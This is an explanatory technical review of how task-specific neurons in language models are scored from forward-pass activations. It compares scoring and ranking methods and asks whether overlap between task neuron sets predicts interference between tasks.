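# Activation-Based Saliency for Locating Task-Specific Neurons in Language Models, and How Well Their Overlap Predicts Interference

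## Neurons, task neuron sets and interference

Activation-based saliency ranks the internal units of a language model, called neurons, by how strongly they respond to text from one task. A researcher runs the model on a small sample of arithmetic problems, for example, records the activity of every neuron, and keeps the highest scorers as the model's arithmetic neurons. Doing the same for translation gives a second set, which usually shares some neurons with the first. Engineers use such sets to decide which parts of a model to remove, edit or retrain. Some also treat a large overlap between two sets as a warning that a change aimed at one task may damage the other. Measuring the overlap takes little compute, but only experiments can show how often the predicted damage occurs.

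### The transformer neuron

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector, and the model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks contain about two thirds of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

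Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the block as a sum over neurons. Leaving out constant terms, its output for a running state x is

FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

Each index i refers to one neuron. Its input weights kᵢ detect a pattern, because the product x · kᵢ is large when the running state x resembles that pattern. The model then applies a nonlinear function f, which might turn negative numbers into zero, for example. The result, aᵢ, is the neuron's activation for that token. The model multiplies aᵢ by the neuron's output weight vector vᵢ, which is the same for every input, and adds the product aᵢvᵢ to the running state. So a neuron always moves the state along the same line, by a distance proportional to its activation.

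Many recent models use a gated version of the layer, which multiplies f(x · kᵢ) by the product of x and a second set of weights, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) report in *Language-Specific Neurons* that Llama 2 has about 352,000 neurons in its 7-billion-parameter version and 2.29 million in its 70-billion-parameter version. A task neuron set contains a chosen percentage of the neurons, those that score highest for one task, so even a 1 per cent cutoff leaves thousands of them.

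Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. One neuron in the sixth layer responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. But the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. A neuron's activity during a task is therefore weak evidence that it specialises in that task.

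### Recording activity and changing it

A forward pass runs the model from input to prediction and produces all the activations. A backward pass works back through the layers from the prediction and computes gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if each activation changed slightly. Activation-based saliency needs only forward passes, while gradient attribution needs both because it combines activations with gradients. The two methods can pick out quite different neurons, even where papers use the same name for them.

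The calibration set is the sample of task text on which a researcher records activations. Its size varies widely. Tang and colleagues, who score neurons by how often they fire, used 100 million tokens per language. *SelectInfer* (2026), a system for running language models on users' own devices, uses chunks of ten prompts and selects the 40 per cent of neurons with the highest raw activity. Neuron sets from chunks of the same task overlapped by 58.6 to 69.5 per cent, depending on the dataset, and sets from different tasks overlapped by 24 to 26 per cent. If *SelectInfer* measures overlap as a share of the two sets' combined neurons, the overlap between different tasks is roughly what chance would produce, since two random selections of 40 per cent would overlap by about 25 per cent.

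Testing whether a neuron matters requires intervening on it. Ablation does this by replacing the neuron's activation with zero, its average, or the value it takes on another input. In a small example from *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), ablating the neurons selective for the financial sense of "bank" made the model worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions but did not change its performance on sentences about river banks.

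Scaling multiplies a neuron's activation instead of replacing it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used gradient attribution to find a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that helps the model name state capitals. They asked 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and varied the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. For most of the questions, this change alone could flip the top answer from the capital to the state.

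Ablation and scaling affect only the run in which they are applied. Weight editing changes the parameters themselves, such as a neuron's output vector, so its effect persists. Fine-tuning also changes parameters permanently, but it does so through further training on new examples, and it can update the whole model or only chosen neurons. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, fine-tuned only the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest gradient scores for each task. This raised Llama-2-7b's average score on six classification tasks from 53.3 to 83.2, while training the same number of random neurons raised it to 54.8.

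Any of these interventions, when aimed at task A, may also change performance on task B. This side effect is called interference, and it counts as damage when performance on B gets worse. Interference can occur in only one direction. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) multiplied the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5, and the fluency of the model's poetry fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no noticeable effect on arithmetic. The paper's explanation is that everything after layer 8 receives the altered state, whereas the arithmetic is already complete by layer 21.

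The case shows two problems with using overlap to predict interference. The number of neurons two sets share is symmetric, so it cannot be used on its own to distinguish the harmful direction from the harmless one. The damage also occurred without any overlap between the amplified neurons, since one set was in layer 8 and the other in layer 21.

### Superposition

Overlap is harder to interpret if a neuron has more than one function. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed why it may have several. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in Korean. They trained very small networks on synthetic data and found that, when each feature was rare, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Storing more features than there are neurons is called superposition, and it means that one neuron takes part in several unrelated features.

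A single neuron could represent both Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server), with positive activations for Korean and negative ones for HTTP. Later layers can tell the two apart by sign, and the two seldom interfere because hardly any text is both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as two features sharing one dimension become rarer, a decoder that can cut off negative values recovers them almost perfectly, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

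This neuron may well score near the top on a calibration set of Korean text, but the sample contains no evidence that HTTP requests also depend on it. Setting the neuron to zero removes both features.

Real neurons can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, and superposition is not their only possible cause. The paper gives the example of a neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each call for a different next token. The loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two, although no features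 overlap in the way superposition requires. The cause hardly matters to someone about to delete the neuron, since it has more than one use either way.

Elhage and colleagues use the word "interference" differently, for the noise that one stored feature adds to the reading of another. Interference between tasks is a change in measured performance, and this noise might contribute to it.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Arora and colleagues are more hopeful about neurons as a unit of study. On a test of subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"), they reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour almost completely using about 200 neurons picked by gradient attribution, with the other neurons held at their average values. These findings are compatible, because a few hundred neurons can be enough for one task and also have other functions,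 which a test of agreement alone would not reveal.

### From pruning to task neurons

An older use of importance scores is pruning, which means deleting a network's least important parts to save memory and time. Researchers who wanted to understand networks looked instead at the most important parts and asked what each one did.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express individual facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. They used gradient attribution and found about four neurons per fact. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. As a baseline, they zeroed neurons chosen by activation alone, which cut the probability by 1.5 per cent.

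The choice of score also changed the overlap. Facts with different relations (a capital city, a birthplace) shared 0.09 neurons on average under the gradient score and 1.92, nearly half of each set, under the activation score. Much of the overlap under the activation score was in neurons that had little to do with the facts. This counts against activation-only scores, though the result covers only one old model and one kind of knowledge.

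Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to predict transfer from neuron overlap in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*. They studied soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed in front of the input while the model itself stays unchanged. Using only forward passes, they compared which neurons two prompts activated to predict whether a prompt trained for one task would work on another. The rank correlation between overlap and actual transfer was 0.50 in RoBERTa-large, which has 330 million parameters, and 0.37 in T5-XXL, which has 11 billion. Comparing the prompt vectors directly did only slightly worse, at 0.45 and 0.34. Su and colleagues guess that larger models have redundant neurons, so two prompts can do similar work through different ones. They did not test whether overlap also predicts interference between tasks.

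Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for neurons that encode skills, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, rather than facts. Their activation-based score ranks a neuron highly if its activation on a trained soft prompt predicts the right label, so it needs labelled examples as well as the prompt. Adding noise to the top-ranked neurons reduced performance on the task much more than adding it to random ones. They also used the ranking to prune the model to 66.6 per cent of its parameters, which made it run about 1.4 times as fast.

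In 2024, Tang and colleagues found neurons that fire mostly for one or two languages. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, and zeroing either language's set harmed the other language, as expected if overlap predicts interference. Also in 2024, Leng and Xiong applied gradient attribution to whole tasks, from sentiment analysis to summarisation. *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024) did so for eight tasks, with a gradient-based score restricted to the most significant tokens. In Leng and Xiong's experiments, however, greater overlap went with better performance on tasks the model had not trained on, so shared neurons can evidently help other tasks as well as harm them.

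### Two questions

Two questions remain. The first is whether the task depends on the neurons that score highly. A very active neuron may contribute nothing to the task, as seems to have been the case for most of those in the BERT baseline. The second is whether the overlap between two task neuron sets predicts interference. It may not, even if the neurons are chosen correctly, because they can affect other tasks through the layers above them.

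If the overlap between task neuron sets reliably predicted interference, it would save a lot of testing. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used gradient attribution to choose neurons for 46 tasks, then ablated each task's set and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. This meant testing 2,070 combinations of source and target task on each of six models, which had 24 to 123 billion parameters. An activation-based score would produce all 46 sets with a few forward passes per task, and comparing the sets takes almost no compute. Adding a 47th task would require recording activations for that task alone, rather than running 92 more ablation tests per model. The saving would be larger for weight edits and fine-tuning, because researchers must make each change before they can measure the damage to other tasks.

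Even a perfect forecast of this kind would cover only the capabilities that have a calibration set. Like ordinary testing, it would miss damage to skills that nobody thought to include.

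## How neurons are scored from forward passes

Building a task neuron set usually takes seven steps: choose the calibration text, choose which of its tokens to count, record the activations, combine them over tokens and examples, normalise them, rank the neurons, and keep a top percentage. Papers differ at every step, and these differences can change which neurons are selected.

Three hypothetical neurons, P, Q and R, illustrate how neurons are scored. On task A, P's activation is always 5.0 and Q's is always 2.0, while R's is 20 on 1 per cent of tokens and zero on the rest. Their output vectors have lengths (norms) of 0.1, 1 and 3, respectively. On task B, their average activations are 5.0, 0.2 and 0.

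### Choosing text and recording activations

For scoring purposes, the calibration text defines the task. *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman et al., 2024) used 500 word problems from GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, to represent mathematical reasoning. These problems also involve reading, so parts of the model unrelated to mathematics can score highly on them. Christ and colleagues therefore also ran general language tests through the model and excluded any part that scored highly on both.

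Most examples contain a question and an answer, and the neurons most active while the model reads the question may differ from those most active while it writes the answer. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) counts only input tokens. In *Training-Free Knowledge Transfer Across Model Scales through Activation-Guided Pruning*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the choice of tokens a setting. They can count the prompt, the generated text or both. For multiple-choice tests, they can count the prompt, the answer options or both. Researchers generally leave out padding, the filler tokens added to make all the examples in a batch the same length.

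The choice of token positions may matter a good deal. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent's pruning of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with their own standard pruning. Both removed the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of neurons in each layer, but the agent averaged activations over the model's whole answer, while the researchers used only the last 700 tokens. The two sets of removed neurons had a Jaccard overlap of 80 per cent, yet the model solved 35 of 50 differential equations after the agent's pruning and only 22 after the researchers' pruning. The researchers attribute this difference to the calibration, although they did not vary the token positions alone.

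In gated layers, a neuron's "activation" can mean either the gate, f(x · k), or the product of the gate and the layer's second weighted sum. *SelectInfer* records the product. Tang and colleagues record only the gate and count the neuron as firing when the gate is positive. The second sum can give the product the opposite sign from the gate, so a rule that works for the gate may fail for the product.

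Scores also need adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks and gives each chosen block a weight. One of the scores in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) multiplies a neuron's activation by the weight of its block, so that neurons in blocks that contribute little do not rank highly.

### Size, variation and frequency

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, define four basic scores. If a(t) is a neuron's activation on token t, and ā is its average over the calibration set, the scores are:

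- mean absolute activation: the average of |a(t)|
- root-mean-square (RMS) activation: the square root of the average of a(t)²
- standard deviation: the square root of the average of (a(t) − ā)²
- firing frequency: the share of tokens on which a(t) > 0

Most neurons are at or near zero on most tokens, so Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as a default that carries no information. Mean absolute activation, RMS and firing frequency all measure departures from zero. Standard deviation instead measures variation across tokens, because a neuron with the same activation on every token carries no information about the input, however large that activation is.

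Among the example neurons, mean absolute activation ranks P first (5.0), Q second (2.0) and R third (0.2). RMS gives more weight to rare large values, which raises R's score to 2.0, equal to Q's. Standard deviation ranks R first, at about 2.0, and gives P and Q zero because their activations never vary. Firing frequency ranks P and Q equal first at 100 per cent and R last at 1 per cent.

The appropriate score depends partly on the planned intervention. RMS measures the typical change in a neuron's activation when a researcher sets it to zero, and the standard deviation measures the typical change when they set it to its average. Setting P's activation to its average on task A would have no effect, while setting it to zero would remove a constant 5.0. Pochinkov and Schoots remove neurons by zeroing them, but use mean absolute activation as their standard score because it performed most reliably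 across models. *SelectInfer* also uses the mean absolute activation per token when it combines datasets.

### Adding the output weights

These scores don't measure how the model uses an activation. P has by far the largest average, but its output vector is so short that P changes the running state by only 0.5.

The best-known way of including the weights is Wanda (pruning by weights and activations), which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed to remove individual weights. For the weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects input j of a layer to output i, the score is

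S = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over all the calibration tokens. Earlier pruning methods simply removed the smallest weights. But a small weight on a large input can affect the output more than a large weight on a small input, and in large language models a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest.

Deleting the weight changes output i by Wᵢⱼxⱼ on each token, and S² is the sum of the squares of these changes. Sun and colleagues also derive S² from SparseGPT, an earlier method that accounts for correlations between inputs. Ignoring those correlations and a small stabilising constant reduces SparseGPT's score to the square of Wanda's. It also avoids inverting a large matrix, which makes the scores up to 300 times faster to compute.

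The same idea works for whole neurons. Deleting a neuron removes the vector a(t)v from the output of its block on every token, where v is the neuron's output vector. The average length of what disappears is

contribution = (average of |a(t)|) · ‖v‖.

Koltcov and colleagues rank neurons with this formula, and in one experiment they replace the average with the RMS. The RMS version follows directly from Wanda, because squaring the Wanda scores of all a neuron's output weights, adding them up and taking the square root gives the same ranking.

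On task A, the contributions are 2.0 for Q, 0.6 for R and 0.5 for P. With RMS instead of the average, R rises to 6.0, well ahead of Q, so the choice between the two measures determines which neuron ranks as most important.

Taking the absolute value of activations before averaging also matters, because positive and negative values can otherwise cancel. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) look for neurons involved in refusing harmful requests. They average the signed activations before multiplying by the output weights, so a neuron at +3 on half the tokens and −3 on the other half would score zero, although it changes the running state on every token.

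Contribution measures how far a neuron moves the running state, but that movement may have little effect on the answer. Gradient attribution instead estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were set to zero, by multiplying the activation by the gradient of the loss. *Beyond Benchmarks* has a forward-only alternative that compares the neuron's output vector with the vector the model uses to score the predicted next token. This captures the neuron's direct effect on that token but not its effect through later layers. *NEAT* (2025) includes a more complete test among its baselines, which ablates one neuron, runs the model again, and measures the change in the log-probability of the model's top prediction.

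### Comparing one task with another

A neuron needed for every task, perhaps for basic grammar, may score highly on all of them. To find neurons specific to one task, researchers therefore compare each neuron's scores on that task with its scores on other text.

Pochinkov and Schoots want to remove one ability (the "forget" task) and keep the others (the "retain" task). Their selective-pruning score is a ratio:

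score = importance on forget task / (importance on retain task + ε).

Importance can be any of their four basic scores, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If A is the task to forget and importance is mean absolute activation, P scores about 1 and Q about 10. R has zero activation on task B, so its score is 0.2/ε, which is the highest of the three when ε is very small.

| Score on task A | P | Q | R | Order |
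|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | P, Q, R |
| RMS activation | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | P, then Q and R level |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | R, then P and Q level |
| Contribution (mean) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | Q, R, P |
| Contribution (RMS) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | R, Q, P |
| Ratio of A to B, ε = 0.01 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 20 | R, Q, P |

The constant ε can change how neurons rank. At ε = 0.1, R's ratio drops to 2.0 and Q's to 6.7, so Q now ranks above R. The score of any neuron that is nearly inactive on the retain task depends heavily on ε.

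Christ and colleagues instead use a set difference. They sum each weight's Wanda scores over the examples for each task, take the top percentage of weights in each layer, and keep only those in the mathematics set that are not in the other task's set. Shi and colleagues apply the same subtraction to neurons rather than single weights, using harmless requests as the comparison.

The neurons that a set difference selects depend on the cutoff, which is how many neurons the researcher keeps per task. Ranked by mean contribution, the top two neurons are Q and R for task A, and P and Q for task B, in that order. If the researcher keeps one neuron per task, Q is specific to A. If the researcher keeps two, Q is in both sets, so R is the neuron specific to A.

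#### Comparing firing frequencies

Tang and colleagues compare how often a neuron fires in seven languages. Their score is called LAPE, for language activation probability entropy. They first measure pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron fires. They then divide each pₖ by the sum over all languages, which gives proportions qₖ that add up to 1, and calculate

LAPE = −Σ qₖ log qₖ.

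This entropy is highest when a neuron fires equally often in every language and zero when it fires in only one. Tang and colleagues select the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

Selecting neurons by entropy alone would also include those that rarely fire. A neuron that fired on a single French token and never again would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's firing frequency in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all frequencies, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages with similar thresholds, 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models, a neuron must fire on more than half the tokens of some language to qualify. R has an entropy of zero but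 fires on only 1 per cent of tokens, so LAPE would exclude it.

The threshold also determines which languages a neuron is assigned to. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), a selected neuron is assigned to every language in which it fires often enough, so the language sets can overlap. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the seven sets add up to about 34,500 neurons, but only about 23,000 are distinct, so each neuron belongs to 1.5 sets on average.

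Whether LAPE would select Q depends on how often Q fires, which cannot be determined from its average activation. If Q has an activation of 2.0 on a tenth of task B's tokens and zero on the rest, it fires on 100 per cent of task A's tokens and 10 per cent of task B's, so its entropy is low. If its activation is 0.2 on every task B token, it fires 100 per cent of the time on both tasks, and LAPE cannot distinguish it from P.

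Tang and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces firing frequencies with mean activations, which would separate Q from P in either case, but in their ablation tests it separated the languages less cleanly than LAPE. Zhang and colleagues (2026) later revised LAPE to subtract a multiple of each neuron's highest frequency from its entropy, which favours neurons that fire often in at least one language.

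#### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and compares the full range of activations, including negative ones. For each neuron and language, it builds a histogram of activation values with 400 bins. The overlap between languages k and l is the area that their two distributions share:

overlap = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₗ(v)) dv,

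where pₖ(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. The result is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. If Q is always at 2.0 on task A and always at 0.2 on task B, its overlap is 0, so this method would pick it out as easily as any neuron could be.

With seven languages, the method considers 21 pairs. For each neuron, it divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other is as small as possible. It assigns the neuron to the smaller group and selects it if that largest overlap falls below a cutoff, such as the lowest 1 per cent. Because a group may contain several languages, the method identifies shared neurons directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, 57.6 per cent of the neurons it assigned to Chinese belonged to Chinese and Japanese together.

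The distribution-aware method may also explain why LAPE found so few English neurons. Tang and colleagues found only 836 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. They suggested that English needs fewer specific neurons because it dominates the training data. The distribution-aware method found English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose negative activations are distinctive. LAPE treats negative activations as inactive, so it may have overlooked many English neurons in Llama 2 as well.

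One drawback of the overlap is that it measures how well two distributions separate but ignores how far apart they are. A neuron whose activation is always 0.001 in one language and 0.002 in another counts as perfectly separated, even if neither value affects the output. The paper compares the overlap with several other measures of how distributions differ. Those that ignore distance selected nearly the same neurons, while those that include it selected different ones.

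#### Neurons as classifiers

Another approach treats each neuron as a classifier of the input. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) used 500 texts in each of six languages. For each neuron, they took its mean output over the tokens of each text and ranked all 3,000 texts by this mean. A neuron's score for French is the average precision of its ranking, which equals 1 if every French text ranks above every text in the other languages.

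They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron whose activation drops only on French text identifies French as well as one whose activation rises only on French text. The method they adapted used each neuron's highest activation in a text, which suits neurons that respond to particular words. They used the average instead to find neurons that respond to a language throughout a text. A neuron like R, which fires rarely but strongly, would score better with the maximum.

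A simpler classifier score is the difference between a neuron's average activations on two kinds of text, divided by a standard deviation. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* uses the standard deviation over all the prompts. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which compares original prose with AI-written text, uses the standard deviation within each kind, which makes the score Cohen's d. It also calculates the correlation between activation and kind of text. All three measures rank neurons in the same order, because the variance over all texts equals the variance within the two kinds plus a term that depends only on the gap between their averages.

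*Atomic Literary Styling* tests 98,304 neurons, so some will separate two samples by chance. To account for this, it divides its significance level of 0.001 by the number of neurons, which gives a threshold of about one in 100 million.

#### What comparison does to overlap

Comparative scores tend to discard neurons that both tasks use, so sets chosen this way should overlap less than sets scored on one task at a time. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, Kojima and colleagues chose 2,000 of 221,184 neurons for each language. Pairs of languages shared between 21 and 93 neurons, whereas two random sets of this size would share only about 18. Every pair therefore overlapped more than chance, and the closest pair about five times as much, although Kojima and colleagues describe the overlap as slight, at under 5 per cent. Some of the excess may arise because the chosen neurons are mostly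 in the first and last few layers.

If two tasks depend equally on the same neuron, using a ratio or a set difference may exclude it from both tasks' sets, even though damaging it would harm both tasks. Low overlap between such sets is therefore weaker evidence that the tasks won't interfere than low overlap between sets scored separately for each task.

### Normalising, ranking and cutting

Some examples produce much larger activations than others and can dominate an average. Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *AWARe*, deal with this by normalising each example. Their aim is to fine-tune a vision-language model without it forgetting earlier tasks, by freezing the most salient parts. For example i and unit k, they calculate

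rᵢₖ = √(Σₜ aᵢₖ(t)²), then nᵢₖ = rᵢₖ / √(Σₘ rᵢₘ²),

where the first sum runs over the tokens in the example and the second over all the units in the layer. The AWARe score of unit k is the average of nᵢₖ over the examples. Multiplying all the activations in one example by ten leaves the score unchanged, and a long example counts no more than a short one.

Liao and colleagues score the outputs of attention layers and of the module that connects vision to language, so their units are not neurons in the sense used here. The formula works equally well for feed-forward neurons, but it does not include output weights, so P would still rank first on task A.

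Some methods also normalise activations token by token. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) divides each token's activations by the length of that token's activation vector before calculating the RMS, and *GLASS* (2025) does the same before averaging. This prevents a few tokens with very large activations from dominating, but it lowers the scores of neurons that are important only on those tokens. If P, Q and R were the only neurons in a layer, R's RMS score would fall from equal to Q's to about a quarter of Q's.

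#### Within a layer or across the model

Ranking neurons across the whole model requires scores that are comparable between layers, and often they are not. Koltcov and colleagues found that activations in their model grew about tenfold with depth. When their agent ranked all the neurons together and marked the lowest 30 per cent for removal, it marked 98 per cent of the neurons in the first four layers. A task neuron set taken from the top of the same ranking would consist mostly of neurons in later layers, whatever the task, so two such sets could overlap for that reason alone.

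Ranking within each layer avoids this, but it takes the same share of neurons from every layer, even layers the task hardly uses. *SelectInfer*, Christ and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues all choose neurons or weights layer by layer. Tang and colleagues rank across the whole model, and the neurons they select are spread very unevenly. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, about 7,000 of the 23,000 are in the second layer, while layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. LAPE is less affected by the growth of activations with depth because it depends on how often a neuron fires, not how strongly.

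Two of the agent's runs removed almost entirely different neurons. One ranked neurons within layers and removed 37,632 of the model's 250,880, mostly late ones. The other ranked them across the model and removed 31,360, mostly early ones. Only 86 neurons were removed in both runs, compared with about 4,700 expected from random selection. Both runs used a score that combines activations with output weights, so most of the difference must come from how the agent ranked the neurons and divided the cuts among layers.

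#### Where to cut

Tang and colleagues keep 1 per cent of neurons, Shi and colleagues keep 3 per cent of each layer, and *SelectInfer* keeps 40 per cent. An alternative is to keep every neuron above a fixed score, but the number kept then depends on the scale of the scores. When Kim and colleagues combined the scores of several inputs to prune a model while it was running, a threshold set in advance on single inputs no longer removed the intended share of neurons. Keeping a fixed number avoided this problem because the selection depends only on the order of the scores.

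A fixed number of neurons per set also makes overlaps easier to compare. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, LAPE selects 836 neurons for English and 6,154 for Spanish, so the Jaccard overlap would be only 0.14 even if every English neuron were also a Spanish one.

In the example, the measured overlap depends strongly on the score, even though the model and tasks stay the same. If a researcher keeps only the top neuron for each task, mean activation selects P for both tasks, so the overlap is 1. Mean contribution selects Q for task A and P for task B, so the overlap is 0.

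Real results can also vary with details that are easy to overlook. *SelectInfer* reports the 24 to 26 per cent overlap between tasks mentioned earlier, but it also reports 68 to 72 per cent in another analysis, which apparently also takes the top 40 per cent of neurons in each layer. Depending on which figure is used, the tasks appear to have little in common or to share most of their neurons.

### What the scores cost

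A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a gradient score takes about three times as much per token as an activation score. It also takes more memory, because intermediate results have to stay in memory until the backward pass uses them. Han and colleagues used gradient attribution on models with up to 123 billion parameters, so Christ and colleagues go too far in describing gradient methods as infeasible for large models.

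Mean absolute activation, RMS, standard deviation and firing frequency need only one or two running totals per neuron, so they add almost no computation to the forward pass. Wanda and its neuron version also need the weight magnitudes, which do not depend on the text. AWARe's normalisation adds a few operations per example. Ratios, set differences and LAPE need forward passes on every task or language they compare, although a researcher can reuse each task's totals in later comparisons. Pochinkov and Schoots's preferred procedure takes more computation because it removes 2 per cent of the neurons at a time and recalculates the scores after each step.

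Average-precision classifier scores and distribution-aware scores need more storage but still no backward pass. To compute average precision, Kojima and colleagues record one number per text for each of about 1.36 million units in Llama 2 7B, or about 4 billion numbers. They count nearly four times as many units as Tang and colleagues do for the same model, so their count must include more than the feed-forward neurons. For distribution-aware scores, histograms with 400 bins for seven languages need 2,800 counts per neuron, or about 1.3 billion for Llama 3.1 8B.

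Avoiding the backward pass does not always save time. Ablating neurons one by one, as in the *NEAT* baseline, uses only forward passes, but in Llama 2 7B it would take about 352,000 of them for each sentence. A single backward pass approximates the effects of all these ablations by assuming that the loss changes linearly as each activation falls to zero. *GLASS*, which offers a gradient score as an alternative to its activation score, recommends using the gradient score to rank neurons, not to predict the damage from removing many of them together.

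The amount of calibration text often affects running time more than the choice between forward and backward passes. *SelectInfer* took about five hours to process 44 million tokens with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU. At that rate, the 700 million tokens that Tang and colleagues used for seven languages would take about 80 hours. The distribution-aware study used 100,000 tokens per language, which would take about five minutes in total, or about fifteen with a gradient score.

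## Can the scores be trusted? Repeatability and single-task tests

Longer calibration texts take more time to process, so they are worth using only if a shorter text would select different neurons. Christ and colleagues checked this for their Wanda-based mathematics score. They drew two random samples of mathematics problems and reading questions, used each to select weights, and counted how many weights the two selections shared. With 100 or more examples, the selections shared at least roughly 95 per cent of their weights, whatever the cutoff.

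This corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.90. At a cutoff of 15 per cent, the selected weights made up less than 2 per cent of the model, so two random selections would have shared almost no weights. But the test covered only one small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and it measured overlap between individual weights rather than whole neurons.

Other activation-based scores look less repeatable. *SelectInfer*'s neuron sets for the same task, chosen by raw activity, overlapped by only about 59 to 70 per cent. Christ and colleagues also tried LAPE, the score based on firing frequencies, on mathematics. They used it to select neurons with each of five random samples of 500 examples, and the effect of pruning those neurons on accuracy often varied widely between samples.

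### Stable averages, unstable examples

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the same neurons matter for every example of a task. They used gradient attribution on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, finding a sentence's indirect object, picking out a colour mentioned in the prompt, easy science questions, and hard science questions. They paired each of 1,000 examples per task with a slightly altered version that had a different right answer. A neuron scored highly if its activation differed between the two versions and the model's answer was sensitive to that difference.

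Li and Subramani kept the top 10 per cent of neurons for each example, about 23,000 to 35,000 depending on the model. They defined the task's set as the neurons that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 examples. In the median case, these common neurons made up only 3.9 per cent of a single example's set with one attribution method and 4.5 per cent with another. Almost no neurons appeared in at least 85 per cent of examples.

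Even 4 per cent is far more than chance would produce. If each example's set were a random tenth of the model, almost no neuron would appear in half of the sets. So each task has a common core, of roughly 900 to 1,600 neurons in a typical example, but most of the neurons that matter for one example don't matter for most others.

This is compatible with the 95 per cent agreement for mathematics, because Christ and colleagues compared one average with another, whereas Li and Subramani compared single examples with the whole group. Suppose neuron X is in the top 10 per cent for 30 per cent of a task's examples, and neuron Y for 20 per cent. In a random sample of 1,000 examples, the observed percentages would usually be within three points of the true ones, so X would almost always rank above Y. A researcher could therefore select the same neurons every time, even if each mattered for only a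 minority of examples.

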